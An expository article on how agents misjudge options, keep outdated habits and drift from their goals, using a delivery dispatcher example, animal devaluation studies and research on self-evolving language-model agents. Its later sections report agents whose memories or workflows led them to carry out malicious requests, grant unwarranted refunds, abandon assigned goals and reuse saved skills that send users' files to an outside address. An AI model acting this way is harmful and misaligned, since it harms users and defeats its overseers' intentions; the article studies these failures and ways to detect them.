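### When the agent stores the winning estimate

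If all the estimates were equally reliable, an inflated estimate does not harm the choice that produced it, because the same route would have won after shrinkage. It does harm later, when the agent stores the estimate and compares it with one it made in another way.

Suppose the dispatcher stores the raw estimate of the best of its three routes, which averages 1.20 for a route worth 0.60. The city then opens a new road known to be worth 0.9. The dispatcher will keep the old route if its stored figure is above 0.9, but should keep it only if the figure is above 1.8, since half of the figure is error. The figure is between 0.9 and 1.8 about 32% of the time, and in those cases the dispatcher stays with a route that is worth less on average than the new road.

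Replacing stored figures selectively makes the bias worse. If the dispatcher overwrites a figure only when a new estimate is higher, ten estimates of a route worth 0 will leave a stored value of 1.54 on average. With thirty estimates, the average will be about 2. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports a similar disappointment, roughly two standard deviations, for a choice among thirty options. An expiry date wouldn't prevent this, because the figure was already wrong when the dispatcher stored it.

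The dispatcher can store the shrunken estimate instead, along with the number of simulations behind it so that it can weight later results correctly when adding them. It also needs to record that it has already applied the correction. If it halves the figure again on retrieval, a route worth 0.60 will appear to be worth 0.30.

### Choosing among many sampled answers

A language model also selects on noisy estimates when it draws many candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of the answers has a variance of 1, and the scoring program adds an independent error with the same variance. With 10 answers, the best score averages 2.18, but the true quality of the chosen answer averages only 1.09. With 100 answers, the averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77. Drawing more answers still improves the result, but the score rises twice as much as the quality does.

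An agent that uses raw scores to decide when to stop will therefore draw too many answers. Suppose it follows the threshold rule from the 2025 paper *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* and loses 0.05 per draw. If it mistakes the score for the answer's worth, it will accept only a score above 2.00. On average, it will draw about 13 answers and net 0.68, though it expects to net 2.00. If it halves the scores first, it will accept any score above 1.53, draw about 7 answers and net 0.77, as it expects.

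Scoring errors are less of a concern when automatic tests do the scoring, as in the code revisions that Hammar and colleagues studied in 2026. But their program also kept the highest-scoring draft, so if the tests missed some kinds of fault, it would favour drafts with those faults. If every draft has a fault that the tests miss, every score is too high, and comparing the drafts won't reveal the fault.

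### Corrections and their costs

Shrinkage takes the least computation of the corrections, because it requires no new simulations. The agent can also evaluate the winning option again and ignore the estimate that made it win, or split its simulations, using half to choose an option and the other half to estimate that option's value. The table compares these corrections for the dispatcher's three routes, when the true values and the errors each have a variance of 1 and each original estimate uses ten simulations. The last column gives the average squared error of the dispatcher's estimate for the chosen route.

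| Method | Simulations | Average estimate of the chosen route | Its average true value | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 30 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| Halve the estimate | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Simulate the winner ten more times and use only those results | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian estimate from all the winner's results | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Choose with half of each route's simulations and value with the other half | 30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.00 |

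Splitting removes the bias without a prior, but the dispatcher then chooses on weaker evidence, ends up with a worse route, and gets a less accurate estimate than the raw one. A fresh evaluation also needs no prior and leaves the choice as good as before, though it takes a third more computation here. If the prior is right, using all the results is better than using only the new ones. The fresh evaluation is safer if the designer distrusts the prior, because its estimate is right on average even if the prior is wrong.

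Nie and colleagues found similar drawbacks in their simulations of bandit rules. Valuing options on held-out samples removed the bias but usually increased the squared error, by up to 35%. Weighting each result by one over the probability that the rule would sample that option also removed the bias, but more than doubled the squared error, because a few results from rarely sampled options received very large weights. A third method estimates each option's value from how likely the results were, given which options the rule sampled. It left at most 18% of the bias in short runs and reduced the squared error in every case they tried, in some by more than half. But it requires exact knowledge of the sampling rule and some added randomness in the agent's choices. Nie and colleagues note that neither this method nor held-out samples can correct data already collected in the ordinary way.

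The hard part of shrinkage is finding the prior, as Ben-Haim objects. The dispatcher can estimate it from the options themselves. If the estimates for forty routes have a variance of 2, and repeated simulations show that errors account for 1 of that, then the true values must have a variance of about 1. *The optimizer's curse* describes both Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping one from a year later as using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which builds this kind of inference into the model. With only three routes, the calculation is too rough to rely on, so the dispatcher would have to include routes from earlier mornings.

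Ben-Haim prefers to do without a prior. He asks how wrong an estimate could be before the option fell below some required value, and measures this robustness as

(estimate − required value) / scale of the likely error

The two estimates from before were 2, with an error variance of 3, and 1.2, with an error variance of 0.2. Their standard deviations, 1.73 and 0.45, can serve as the scales. If the dispatcher requires at least 0.5, the robustness is 0.87 for the first option and 1.57 for the second, so it should take the second. If it requires at least 1.1, the first is better, with a robustness of 0.52 compared with 0.22. With this method, the dispatcher chooses a requirement instead of a prior, and it doesn't learn what to expect from the option it takes.

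To check an agent for this kind of bias, a designer can record its estimate of each option it chooses and then evaluate the option again with new simulations. For the dispatcher's raw estimates, the difference would average 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, so after about 45 decisions the average would be three standard errors from zero. The designer should do the same for a random sample of rejected options, since the agent will never learn from its own experience that it misjudged them.

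The comparison has to group options by the agent's estimates, not by their actual value. Denrell points out that if a Bayesian learner with this prior takes one sample of an option worth 5, it will estimate the value at only 2.5 on average. A designer who tested the dispatcher only on routes known to be excellent would conclude that it was badly biased, even though its estimates are right on average over all the routes it meets.

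## Checking whether stored habits still serve the goal

The dispatcher can discover that it overrates a route by running new simulations, but only if it scores the results by its current goal. Suppose the company decides that saving money matters three times as much as before. The dispatcher's records of driving times and deliveries are still accurate, but the values it calculated from them may now rank the routes in the wrong order.

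Psychologists test animals for this problem using a method called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to act for a reward, make the reward worthless to it, and see whether the action continues.

### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats one food for pressing a lever and another food regardless of what they did. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated strictly within each session. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the food from the lever, and the others to the free food. All the rats could then press the lever again, but no food came. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

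Every rat had an aversion to one of the foods, so a general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing the lever produced something unpleasant, because it produced nothing. They must have known which food the lever had given and used that food's new value. Psychologists call such an action *goal-directed*.

Longer training changes the result. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews experiments in which extensively trained rats kept pressing a lever for a food they no longer wanted. An animal that worked out the consequences of pressing would foresee the unwanted food and stop. But if it has stored only a single number for how good pressing is, the number doesn't record which food made it high. Its new aversion to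 the food won't change the number until it presses again and experiences the result. Psychologists call an action that persists in this way a *habit*.

An animal that keeps working for food after the food has lost its value isn't necessarily acting from habit. According to *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), it may instead have failed to recall what the action leads to, or failed to act on what it recalls. The paper adds that extensively trained animals ignore the lost value only when the test withholds the food.

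### Choosing the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates an action's value both by searching through its consequences and by looking up a stored value. In their model, the brain also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses the more certain one.

Early in training, search gives more certain estimates than stored values because it makes better use of limited experience. One encounter with food immediately changes search's estimates for all the actions that lead to it, whereas stored values pass the information back one step at a time. But a search can't examine every branch, so each step adds some error. In simulations of a rat that has to press a lever and then enter a food tray, the stored value for pressing eventually became more certain than the estimate from search. Search remained more certain for entering the tray because that action is only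 one step from the food.

The model also covers rats that learn two actions for two different foods. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, so search remains more certain, and real rats trained this way stay sensitive to devaluation. The evidence about the food tray is weaker. Rats kept adjusting how often they entered it, but in the experiment Daw and colleagues show, the effect was significant only when the analysis combined several groups.

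Brain damage can disrupt one kind of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to it even after moderate training.

This account explains which estimate the brain uses, but not how a habit could save time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that in this model the search runs every time, even when the brain ends up using the stored value. Rats deciding which way to turn in a maze often pause and look from side to side, and they do this less after long training. If the search always ran, they should pause just as often after training as before.

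### Weighing deliberation against delay

Keramati and colleagues instead have the brain decide whether to search at all. It deliberates about an action *a* only if

VPI(*a*) > *R* × τ

Here τ is the time that deliberation takes and *R* is the average reward per unit of time, so the right-hand side is the reward the animal gives up by waiting. VPI(*a*) is the value of perfect information about *a* alone. As before, this information has value because it might change the choice. The rule calculates VPI(*a*) from the habit system's estimates of each action's value and their uncertainty.

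This is a value-of-computation rule, with the simplifying assumption that deliberation reveals the exact value. It produces habits because practice makes stored values more certain, until further deliberation is no longer worth the delay.

The dispatcher can use the same rule. A route scores one point for each parcel delivered on time and loses one for every £10 spent, so the river road has a stored value of 8 (11 parcels and £30) and the bridge has a stored value of 6 (7 parcels and £10). The van earns an average of 0.1 points a minute, and deliberating about a route takes two minutes, so the delay loses 0.2 points. The table assumes that the possible values of each route are normally distributed around its stored value.

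| Stored values | Standard deviation of each | Value of deliberating about either route | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6, early in training | 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Deliberate |
| 8 and 6, after practice | 1 | 0.008 | 0.20 | Use the stored values |
| 7 and 7, after practice | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Deliberate |

The last row shows why, under the rule, rats kept deliberating when they had a choice between two equally good foods. The stored values of the two options stayed so close that knowing more could always change the choice. The rule also implies that the rats would form a habit if one food were much better than the other, whereas Daw and colleagues' model implies that they would keep deliberating. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

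Whether habits form depends heavily on the cost of deliberation. According to *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* (2013), which adopts the same rule, the stored values may never take over if this cost is too low. In the table, they would never take over if the delay cost less than 0.008.

### When a change of goal triggers no review

The company now triples the weight on money, so the dispatcher loses three points for every ten pounds. The river road is now worth 11 − 9 = 2 points and the bridge 7 − 3 = 4. The dispatcher would gain two points every morning by switching to the bridge, ten times what it would lose by spending two minutes reviewing the river road. But the rule calculates the value of deliberating from the stored values of 8 and 6, which haven't changed. The result is still 0.008, so the dispatcher takes the river road without reviewing it.

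Keramati and colleagues' simulations show the same failure. They trained a simulated animal for either 40 or 240 trials, then changed the value of the food from 1 to −1, but only in the part of the model used for deliberation. After 40 trials the animal was still deliberating, and it immediately became no more likely to press the lever than to take the alternative action. The animal trained for 240 trials had stopped deliberating after about 100, and devaluation caused no sharp change in its behavior.

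The simulated animal did eventually adapt. No food came during the test, so its average reward fell, and it gave up less reward by waiting. The stored value of pressing also fell towards that of the alternative, which made deliberation more valuable. The animal resumed deliberating because the rewards had stopped, and the food's new value affected its choice only after that.

How long the failure lasts therefore depends on what updates the stored values. Suppose the dispatcher scores each trip by the new weights and moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards that score. After three trips, the river road's stored value is down to 6.4, close enough to the bridge's 6 for the rule to trigger deliberation. If the code that scores the trips still uses the old weights, the stored value will stay at 8 and the rule will never trigger deliberation. Even three trips may be too many if the habit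 can do serious damage.

Keramati and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation. In their model, telling people that circumstances have changed affects what they know but not whether they deliberate, yet people can sometimes override a habit when they learn this. They suggest testing the assumption with rats that have learned to find food in one arm of a maze. The model would be wrong if a few visits to that arm without reliable food made the rats fall back on a habitual turn, because those visits change only what the goal-directed system knows.

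Daw and colleagues' model fails differently. Its search always runs and finds that the food is now worthless, but the brain uses the stored value instead if that value is more certain, no matter how much the two estimates disagree. Contact with the devalued food can shift control back to the search by making the search's estimate more certain. A designer whose system can run both methods could instead treat a large disagreement as a reason for review.

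Deliberation can also depend on an outdated value. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats trained while hungry pressed a lever for food just as much when they were less hungry, unless they had eaten the food in that state before the test. A rat may correctly predict which food the lever will bring and still value that food as much as it did when hungry. A review of the dispatcher's routes would fail in the same way if it used an old penalty for lateness instead of the current utility function.

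### Evidence from people

It has been much harder to show that practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained only 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of which used Tricomi's task. In one of the other three, people pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Longer training did not make people more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. *Enhanced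 Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) also found no effect from five times as many training trials, though all took place in a single session.

Two later studies, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, again found no effect of longer training on the snack task. Most participants hardly changed their responses to the snack they had eaten, even after one day of training, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later.

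They replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money, and later announced that one picture would now lose money. Among 107 participants, those with three days of training were no more habitual than those with one, and most people in both groups adapted. Those who didn't adapt were more likely to have misunderstood the announcement, judging by how they rated the two pictures before the test. In the two snack studies, people whose appetite for the snack had fallen less were also more likely to look habitual. This is good evidence that those studies mistook some deliberate choices for habits.

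Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) had no more success detecting habits with a different test, in which responding prevents the reward instead of producing it (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

But practice does seem to have a lasting effect. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. When they responded within about half a second to a second, those with more training were more biased towards the set they had practised most. The bias had largely disappeared at 2.5 to 3 seconds, so people could apparently override the practised response if they had time. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) used a phone game that people played in daily life, and did find that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation.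 But those who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more training and more rewards.

### Checks for a designer

A designer can run a devaluation test on a copy of the agent. For the dispatcher, this means turning off learning, changing the weight on money, and recording which stored values and compiled rules still determine the route. An unchanged route isn't necessarily a fault, because it may be best under both goals. The designer should therefore also compute a route for each of the same mornings by fresh deliberation under the new goal, and count only the mornings when it differs from the stored one.

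The human experiments suggest two precautions. The designer should first check that the copy has registered the change by asking it to rank simple outcomes under the new goal. If it still prefers an expensive delivery that it should now reject, the problem may be how it received the goal rather than a habit. The test should also include mornings with very little time to decide, because an agent that can override its habits given enough time may still follow them when rushed.

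If an agent stores the goal along with each value or rule, it can find which ones a change in the goal affects. The dispatcher could label every stored value with the version of the utility function that produced it. When the company changes the weights, the dispatcher could mark the old values as uncertain by restoring their standard deviations to 3, which raises the value of deliberating about either route to 0.45.

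The dispatcher has to do this for all the routes together. If it reviewed only the bridge, it would compare the bridge's new value of 4 with the river road's outdated 8 and keep the river road. Even raising every standard deviation to 3 isn't enough for a route that looked very poor under the old goal. If the route's stored value were 0, deliberating about it would still be worth only 0.004, although it might now be the best route. After a known change of goal, recalculating every value is safer. This takes little computation if the dispatcher has stored the number of parcels delivered on time separately from the money spent, since it only has to combine them with new weights.

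A compiled rule that specifies an action has no such parts to recombine, so the agent may need a new rule for the same situation. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes an experiment in which people made fewer mistakes after devaluation if they planned a specific response to each cue than if they only resolved not to pursue the devalued outcome. But it cites another study in which such plans failed to break smoking habits.

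Labels don't help when a goal changes without anyone recording it, for example when customers start to care more about cost and nobody updates the utility function. This requires reviews on a schedule, in which someone confirms the current goal and the agent then recalculates its values. If a review costs *C*, an outdated habit loses *L* per decision, and the chance of an unrecorded change before any given decision is a small number *h*, the best interval between reviews is roughly

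√(2*C* / (*hL*)) decisions

Suppose reviewing both routes lowers the dispatcher's score by 0.4 points, following an outdated habit lowers it by 2 points a morning (*L*), and the goal changes about once in 500 mornings (*h*). The dispatcher should review the routes every 14 mornings. The designer has to estimate *h* and *L* from past changes of goal and the harm they caused, because an estimate based on the stored values would again make the review look unnecessary.

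## Checking whether control of thinking has changed what the agent pursues

Suppose the dispatcher passes every review of its stored habits, yet the van keeps arriving late in one part of the city. The company may suspect that the dispatcher has stopped caring about punctuality there. This could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different repair:

- The utility function has changed. For example, an edit has cut the reward for a punctual parcel in that district from one point to half a point.
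- The effective goal has changed. The utility function is the same, but another goal, such as avoiding tolls, now explains the dispatcher's choices better.
- Only the means have changed. The dispatcher still aims at punctual, cheap deliveries but has adopted a new way of pursuing them, possibly a bad one.

### Observations that separate the three claims

Comparing an agent's stored utility function with the original will reveal an edit. This check is harder with an agent built on a language model. Its nearest equivalent to a utility function is often the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. But the model's trained parameters also shape what the agent pursues, and nobody can yet reliably infer a goal from them.

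To separate the other two claims, the designer needs a situation where the old goal and the suspected new one lead to different actions. Suppose the tunnel becomes free and the city opens a fast toll bridge. A dispatcher that is following its old rule about the tunnel will avoid the tunnel and use the bridge, whereas one that is trying to avoid tolls will use the tunnel and refuse the bridge, even when the time saved is worth the toll.

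| Test | Utility function changed | Effective goal changed | Only the means changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the stored utility function with the original | Different | Same | Same |
| Tell the agent what each option will lead to, at no cost | It chooses by the new function | It still chooses against the old goal | It chooses by the old goal |
| Block its usual method | It finds another way to serve the new function | It finds another way to the new outcome | It finds another way to the old goal |

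In the second test, a habit can look like a changed goal because a compiled rule may fire regardless of what the agent has just learned. The third test can reveal the habit, since a fixed rule can't find a new way to reach an outcome. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes procedural drift, where an agent reinforces poor strategies, from goal drift, where biases in its memory move its behaviour away from its original instructions.

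Before running these tests, the designer has to establish that something has changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) deals with replacing the language model inside an agent, but its standard applies here too. It counts a difference in behaviour as drift only if the difference exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged agent. Because the agent's own assessment may be too optimistic, the paper adds an independent model's judgement and a comparison with known correct answers.

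### When finding out costs too much

An agent can seem to have a new goal just because thinking takes time and computation. Suppose option A gives the agent a utility of 10 but has a 0.3 chance of doing harm, which its utility function values at −8. Option B gives 7 and does no harm. Without further information, A has an expected utility of 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6, so the agent prefers A.

If the agent first found out whether the harm would occur, it would take A in the harmless cases and B in the others, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1. The information is therefore worth 1.5, since A averages 7.6 without it. If getting the information reduces the payoff by 2, the agent does better to take A without it, because 9.1 − 2 = 7.1 is less than 7.6.

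In the harmful cases, A turns out to be worth 2, and the agent has passed up an option worth 7. Someone who watched only those cases, and assumed that the agent knew what would happen, would conclude that it valued A at 7 or more and so gave the harm a weight of at most 3. But the utility function still gives it a weight of 8. The conclusion depends on what the observer thinks the agent knew:

| The observer's assumption | Weights of harm that fit the choice of A |
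|---|---|
| The agent knew that the harm would occur | At most 3 |
| The agent knew only that the chance was 0.3, and couldn't find out more | At most 10 |
| The agent knew the chance and could have found out more at a cost of 2 | At most about 9.7 |

The designer can check by telling the agent, for free, that A will do harm. An agent with a weight of 8 will switch to B, while one with a weight below 3 will stay with A. The designer can also tell them apart by reducing the cost of the information to 1. The first agent will then buy it, but the second won't pay anything for it, because no answer would change its choice.

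Although its utility function is unchanged, the agent does harm in about 300 of every 1,000 such decisions, and checking would have prevented all of that harm. Whether skipping the check is a fault depends on whether the 2 points deducted for checking reflect the real value of the computing time. If the designer deducted 2 points for time worth only 0.5, checking would have netted 8.6 points, and the agent loses 1 point per decision by not checking. A designer who inspected only the weight on harm would miss this error, because that weight is unchanged.

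The charge can also make an agent ignore a consideration altogether. The information about harm is worth at most 1.875, when the chance of harm is 0.375 and A and B are equally good. An agent charged 2 to check for this harm will therefore never check, however likely the harm is.

### When training misjudges which thoughts are useful

An agent learns which thoughts are worthwhile from a score, and that score may leave out part of what the utility function includes. Suppose checking for harm now lowers utility by only 1, so the agent should check. During training, however, the score includes only half of the harms, perhaps because only half of the people affected complain. In the harmful cases, A seems to be worth 6 on average instead of 2, so switching to B seems to gain 1 instead of 5. The agent learns that checking is worth 0.3, which is less than 1, and stops doing it.

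If someone tells this agent that A will do harm, so that it doesn't have to check for itself, it can still use its utility function to choose B. Its goal is unchanged, but its training has taught it not to check. Varying the penalty for checking distinguishes this case from one where the agent doesn't check because the penalty is too high. An agent with an accurate measure starts checking when the penalty falls below 1.5, but this agent starts only when it falls below 0.3.

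The damage is greater if the same score also trains the agent's choice of action. Suppose the score registers only a quarter of the harms. A then seems to be worth 8 even in the harmful cases, so the agent may learn to take A even after someone has told it about the harm. Its effective goal then gives the harm a weight of about 2, although the written utility function still gives it a weight of 8.

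A learned measure can also reward a thought that improves only the score, as with the heuristic in Eurisko that obtained credit for other heuristics' discoveries. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful, but doesn't authorize the agent to use it more widely. An agent that keeps whatever works locally may keep updates whose safety assumptions fail elsewhere. Chen and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism of drift and don't claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

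### A learned procedure that searches for something else

A procedure that an agent has learned may be a search with its own objective. Suppose the dispatcher learns a route planner by keeping whichever version delivers the most parcels on time. In the suburbs where the planner is trained, wide roads are usually fast, and the winning version searches for wide roads. In the old city centre, the fastest streets are often narrow, so the planner sends the van on long detours. If the ring road closes, a habit of using it will fail, but this planner will find another wide road. A more powerful search would help the planner find wide roads without making it better at delivering parcels.

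Hubinger and colleagues introduced a theory of this possibility in 2019 and called it *mesa-optimization*. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes mesa-optimization as learned optimization within a trained model. Training selects a procedure by its results, so it can't distinguish a search for the original goal from a search for something that always accompanied the goal in the training cases.

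There are several reasons for doubt. A procedure can get good results by following a large collection of rules without searching for anything, and then it has no separate objective to discover. If it does search, it may search for the right thing, especially if the training cases include some narrow roads that are fast. And behaviour alone seldom identifies the objective. A long detour could come from a search for wide roads, few junctions or familiar streets, or from a mistake about traffic. The designer would need many cases where these explanations predict different routes, or a way to examine the search directly.

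An agent may also mistake a means for the goal without any hidden search. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that comes to treat a thorough literature review as its main purpose, when the review was supposed to serve a research project.

### Goals that change under reflection

The dispatcher's utility function rewards parcels that arrive "on time". Suppose the company never defined that phrase. A parcel may arrive ten minutes late while the customer is still at home, or at the scheduled time but after the customer has gone out. The dispatcher may settle on a definition by thinking about such cases, and its ranking of routes will then change.

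There is a strong argument that reflection won't change a clear goal. It holds that an agent will almost always reject a replacement goal, which Doyle calls predicted conservatism. The theorems on goal preservation are attempts to make this claim exact. Discovering that someone else chose the goal makes no difference unless the agent already cares where its goals come from. On this view, a capable system has no reason to replace its goals deliberately, though an immature one may damage them by accident.

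The argument assumes that the agent has a clear goal to judge by. People often don't have one, and work out what they want by something like philosophical reasoning. If highly capable agents are similarly unclear about their goals, reflection could change those goals without violating any earlier standard, because no earlier standard settled what the goals should be.

Human examples are hard to classify as changes in goals or changes in means. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, recalls that at 18 he meant never to have children because they would distract him from research. He now has five and still has a research career. He presents this as a changed goal, but by his own account he wanted to avoid children to protect his research, so he may only have learned that this was unnecessary.

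A designer can check whether the goal has changed by testing the revised goal on cases that the old one already decided. The dispatcher has clarified its goal if its new definition of punctuality settles only the doubtful cases, but it has changed the goal if a parcel that arrives a day late now counts as punctual. Control of thinking can affect the definition by determining which cases the dispatcher considers and when it stops considering them. For example, a dispatcher that thinks only about customers who were out may define punctuality by whether somebody answers the door.

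Stroganov's experiments let language models revise themselves in this way. Each of six models started with an empty system prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Some runs had no assigned goal, while in others the model was asked to make itself either better or happier. Over 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity kept recurring in the prompts of all six models, even in a run that lasted 101 rounds. A search of the 134 prompts from runs with no assigned goal found no vocabulary of domination, deception or power-seeking.

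The models differed much more in when they stopped. In every run, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared that they had finished, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. The request for happiness also changed what the prompts were about. In 8 of those 18 runs, the final prompt no longer described a user to help and instead addressed the model's own state.

Stroganov points out that these findings concern the text of the prompts, and behaviour can be quite different. In a blind comparison of answers written under successive prompts, a judge found no reliable difference in any of 20 pairs from GPT-4o. If a model can keep rewriting its prompt without changing its answers, stable values in the prompt are weak evidence of stable behaviour.

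*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) also measured performance. It gave coding agents different statements of values, such as openness or conservation, and let some of them revise these statements as they worked. The range of average final scores was three times as wide when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. The scores can't show whether the agents worked out what their values meant for the task or replaced them with whatever scored well.

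### Safe behaviour before and after self-change

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they change themselves, and called the harmful changes *misevolution*. One coding agent summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems. Another system spent 20 rounds improving its workflow, the sequence of steps it used to write code. The researchers then asked both for malicious software. In a separate test, seven language models read records of past customer interactions and their outcomes before answering a new query.

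| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of customer interactions | Actions against the interests of users or others | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

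The warning for the two kinds of memory was to treat memories as references and decide independently. The warning for the workflow, given at its final step, was to pay attention to safety. Both warnings helped, but neither restored the original behaviour.

The workflow result has a mundane explanation. The improved workflow wrote three answers and tended to select the most detailed one. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. Selecting the most detailed draft presumably helped with ordinary programming, which was all the optimization measured. The agent had gained a better method for writing code and used it on requests it should have refused.

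Shao and colleagues also tested models trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in all of them, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The tests of tools found unsafe behavior, but they had no earlier baseline, so the agents may have been just as careless before they began to collect tools. Across eight models, agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Agents that looked for tools online were even less careful. The best model refused only 7.3% of projects with hidden malicious code, though this rose to 69% when it was asked to assess safety first.

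### What harmless experience teaches

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked for the cause of the decline. Their agents stored lessons only from harmless tasks, and the language models' parameters stayed fixed. For all seven models, the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on one set of web tasks, 2 to 7 on another, and 3 to 12 on household tasks in a simulator. On the first set, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%, and GPT-4o from 37% to 50%.

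A longer prompt alone might have caused this, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of equal length. In the version where GPT-4o updated its memory as it worked, it carried out 51% of the requests in the first set with the lessons. With the extra instructions it carried out 38%, close to its original 37%, so the content of the lessons mattered.

Zhao and colleagues examined individual cases where a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons taught the agent how to proceed with a task, which made it more inclined to act than to refuse. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the response became unsafe mainly because the lesson corrected a formatting error that had kept the agent from finishing. Those agents had been safe only because they couldn't complete the task, so their original scores overstated their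 caution.

Adding memories of refused requests limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then succeeded less often on harmless tasks. Without such memories, harmful behaviour kept rising, including in runs of more than 800 steps.

### Harm that nobody requested

In these experiments, a person asked the agent to do harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would later do harm when given harmless tasks. Each agent went through 18 tasks, half of them malicious and written by an attacker, and saved skills as it went. It then received three harmless tasks in a new session, with only its saved skills carried over. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the standard setup. A later user asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends out that user's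 files too.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills. In the new session, 19 retrieved them and 15 did harm. The rate of harm in that session was near zero without saved skills, averaged 1.5% with skills learned only from harmless tasks, and averaged 13.1% after malicious tasks. All the agents ran on the same language model, so these rates may not hold for other models.

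Mao and colleagues' main remedy checks each skill for unsafe steps when the agent writes it and takes risk into account when the agent retrieves it. For one agent, the table compares this remedy with a gentler version and with a control that managed skills by usefulness alone.

| Method | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Manage skills by usefulness alone | 8.0% | 72.0% |
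| Check skills for safety | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Check for safety, but keep a repair only if the skill still works | 5.3% | 52.0% |

The control cut harm by more than half and completed the most tasks, so ordinary housekeeping may account for much of the benefit. The safety checks reduced harm further, but even the gentler version completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than the control.

### Changed goals or weaker safeguards

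Together, the results from Zhao and colleagues and from Mao and colleagues suggest that harmless experience mainly weakens safeguards. It made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, but rarely led them to do harm during harmless work. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal would probably pursue it in both situations. The harm that Mao and colleagues found in harmless work came from particular stored procedures, so it looks more like a bad habit than a new goal.

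The customer-service results come closer to a changed goal. In a 100-round simulation, Shao and colleagues' agent behaved steadily until about round 60. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings, having recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This resembles a learned measure of success that rewards high ratings instead of good service. However, the 71.8% in the table comes from 40 cases with handwritten histories, so it measures how models respond to misleading memories, not how often they form such memories themselves.

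Two other papers report shifts away from an assigned goal or constraint. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that initially aligned models moved towards unaligned strategies when those strategies earned more reward, and that alignment by reinforcement learning gave limited protection against this. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, agents had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it. The assigned goal hadn't changed, so this is some evidence that their effective goal had, though the agents may have taken the record as a guide to what the task required.

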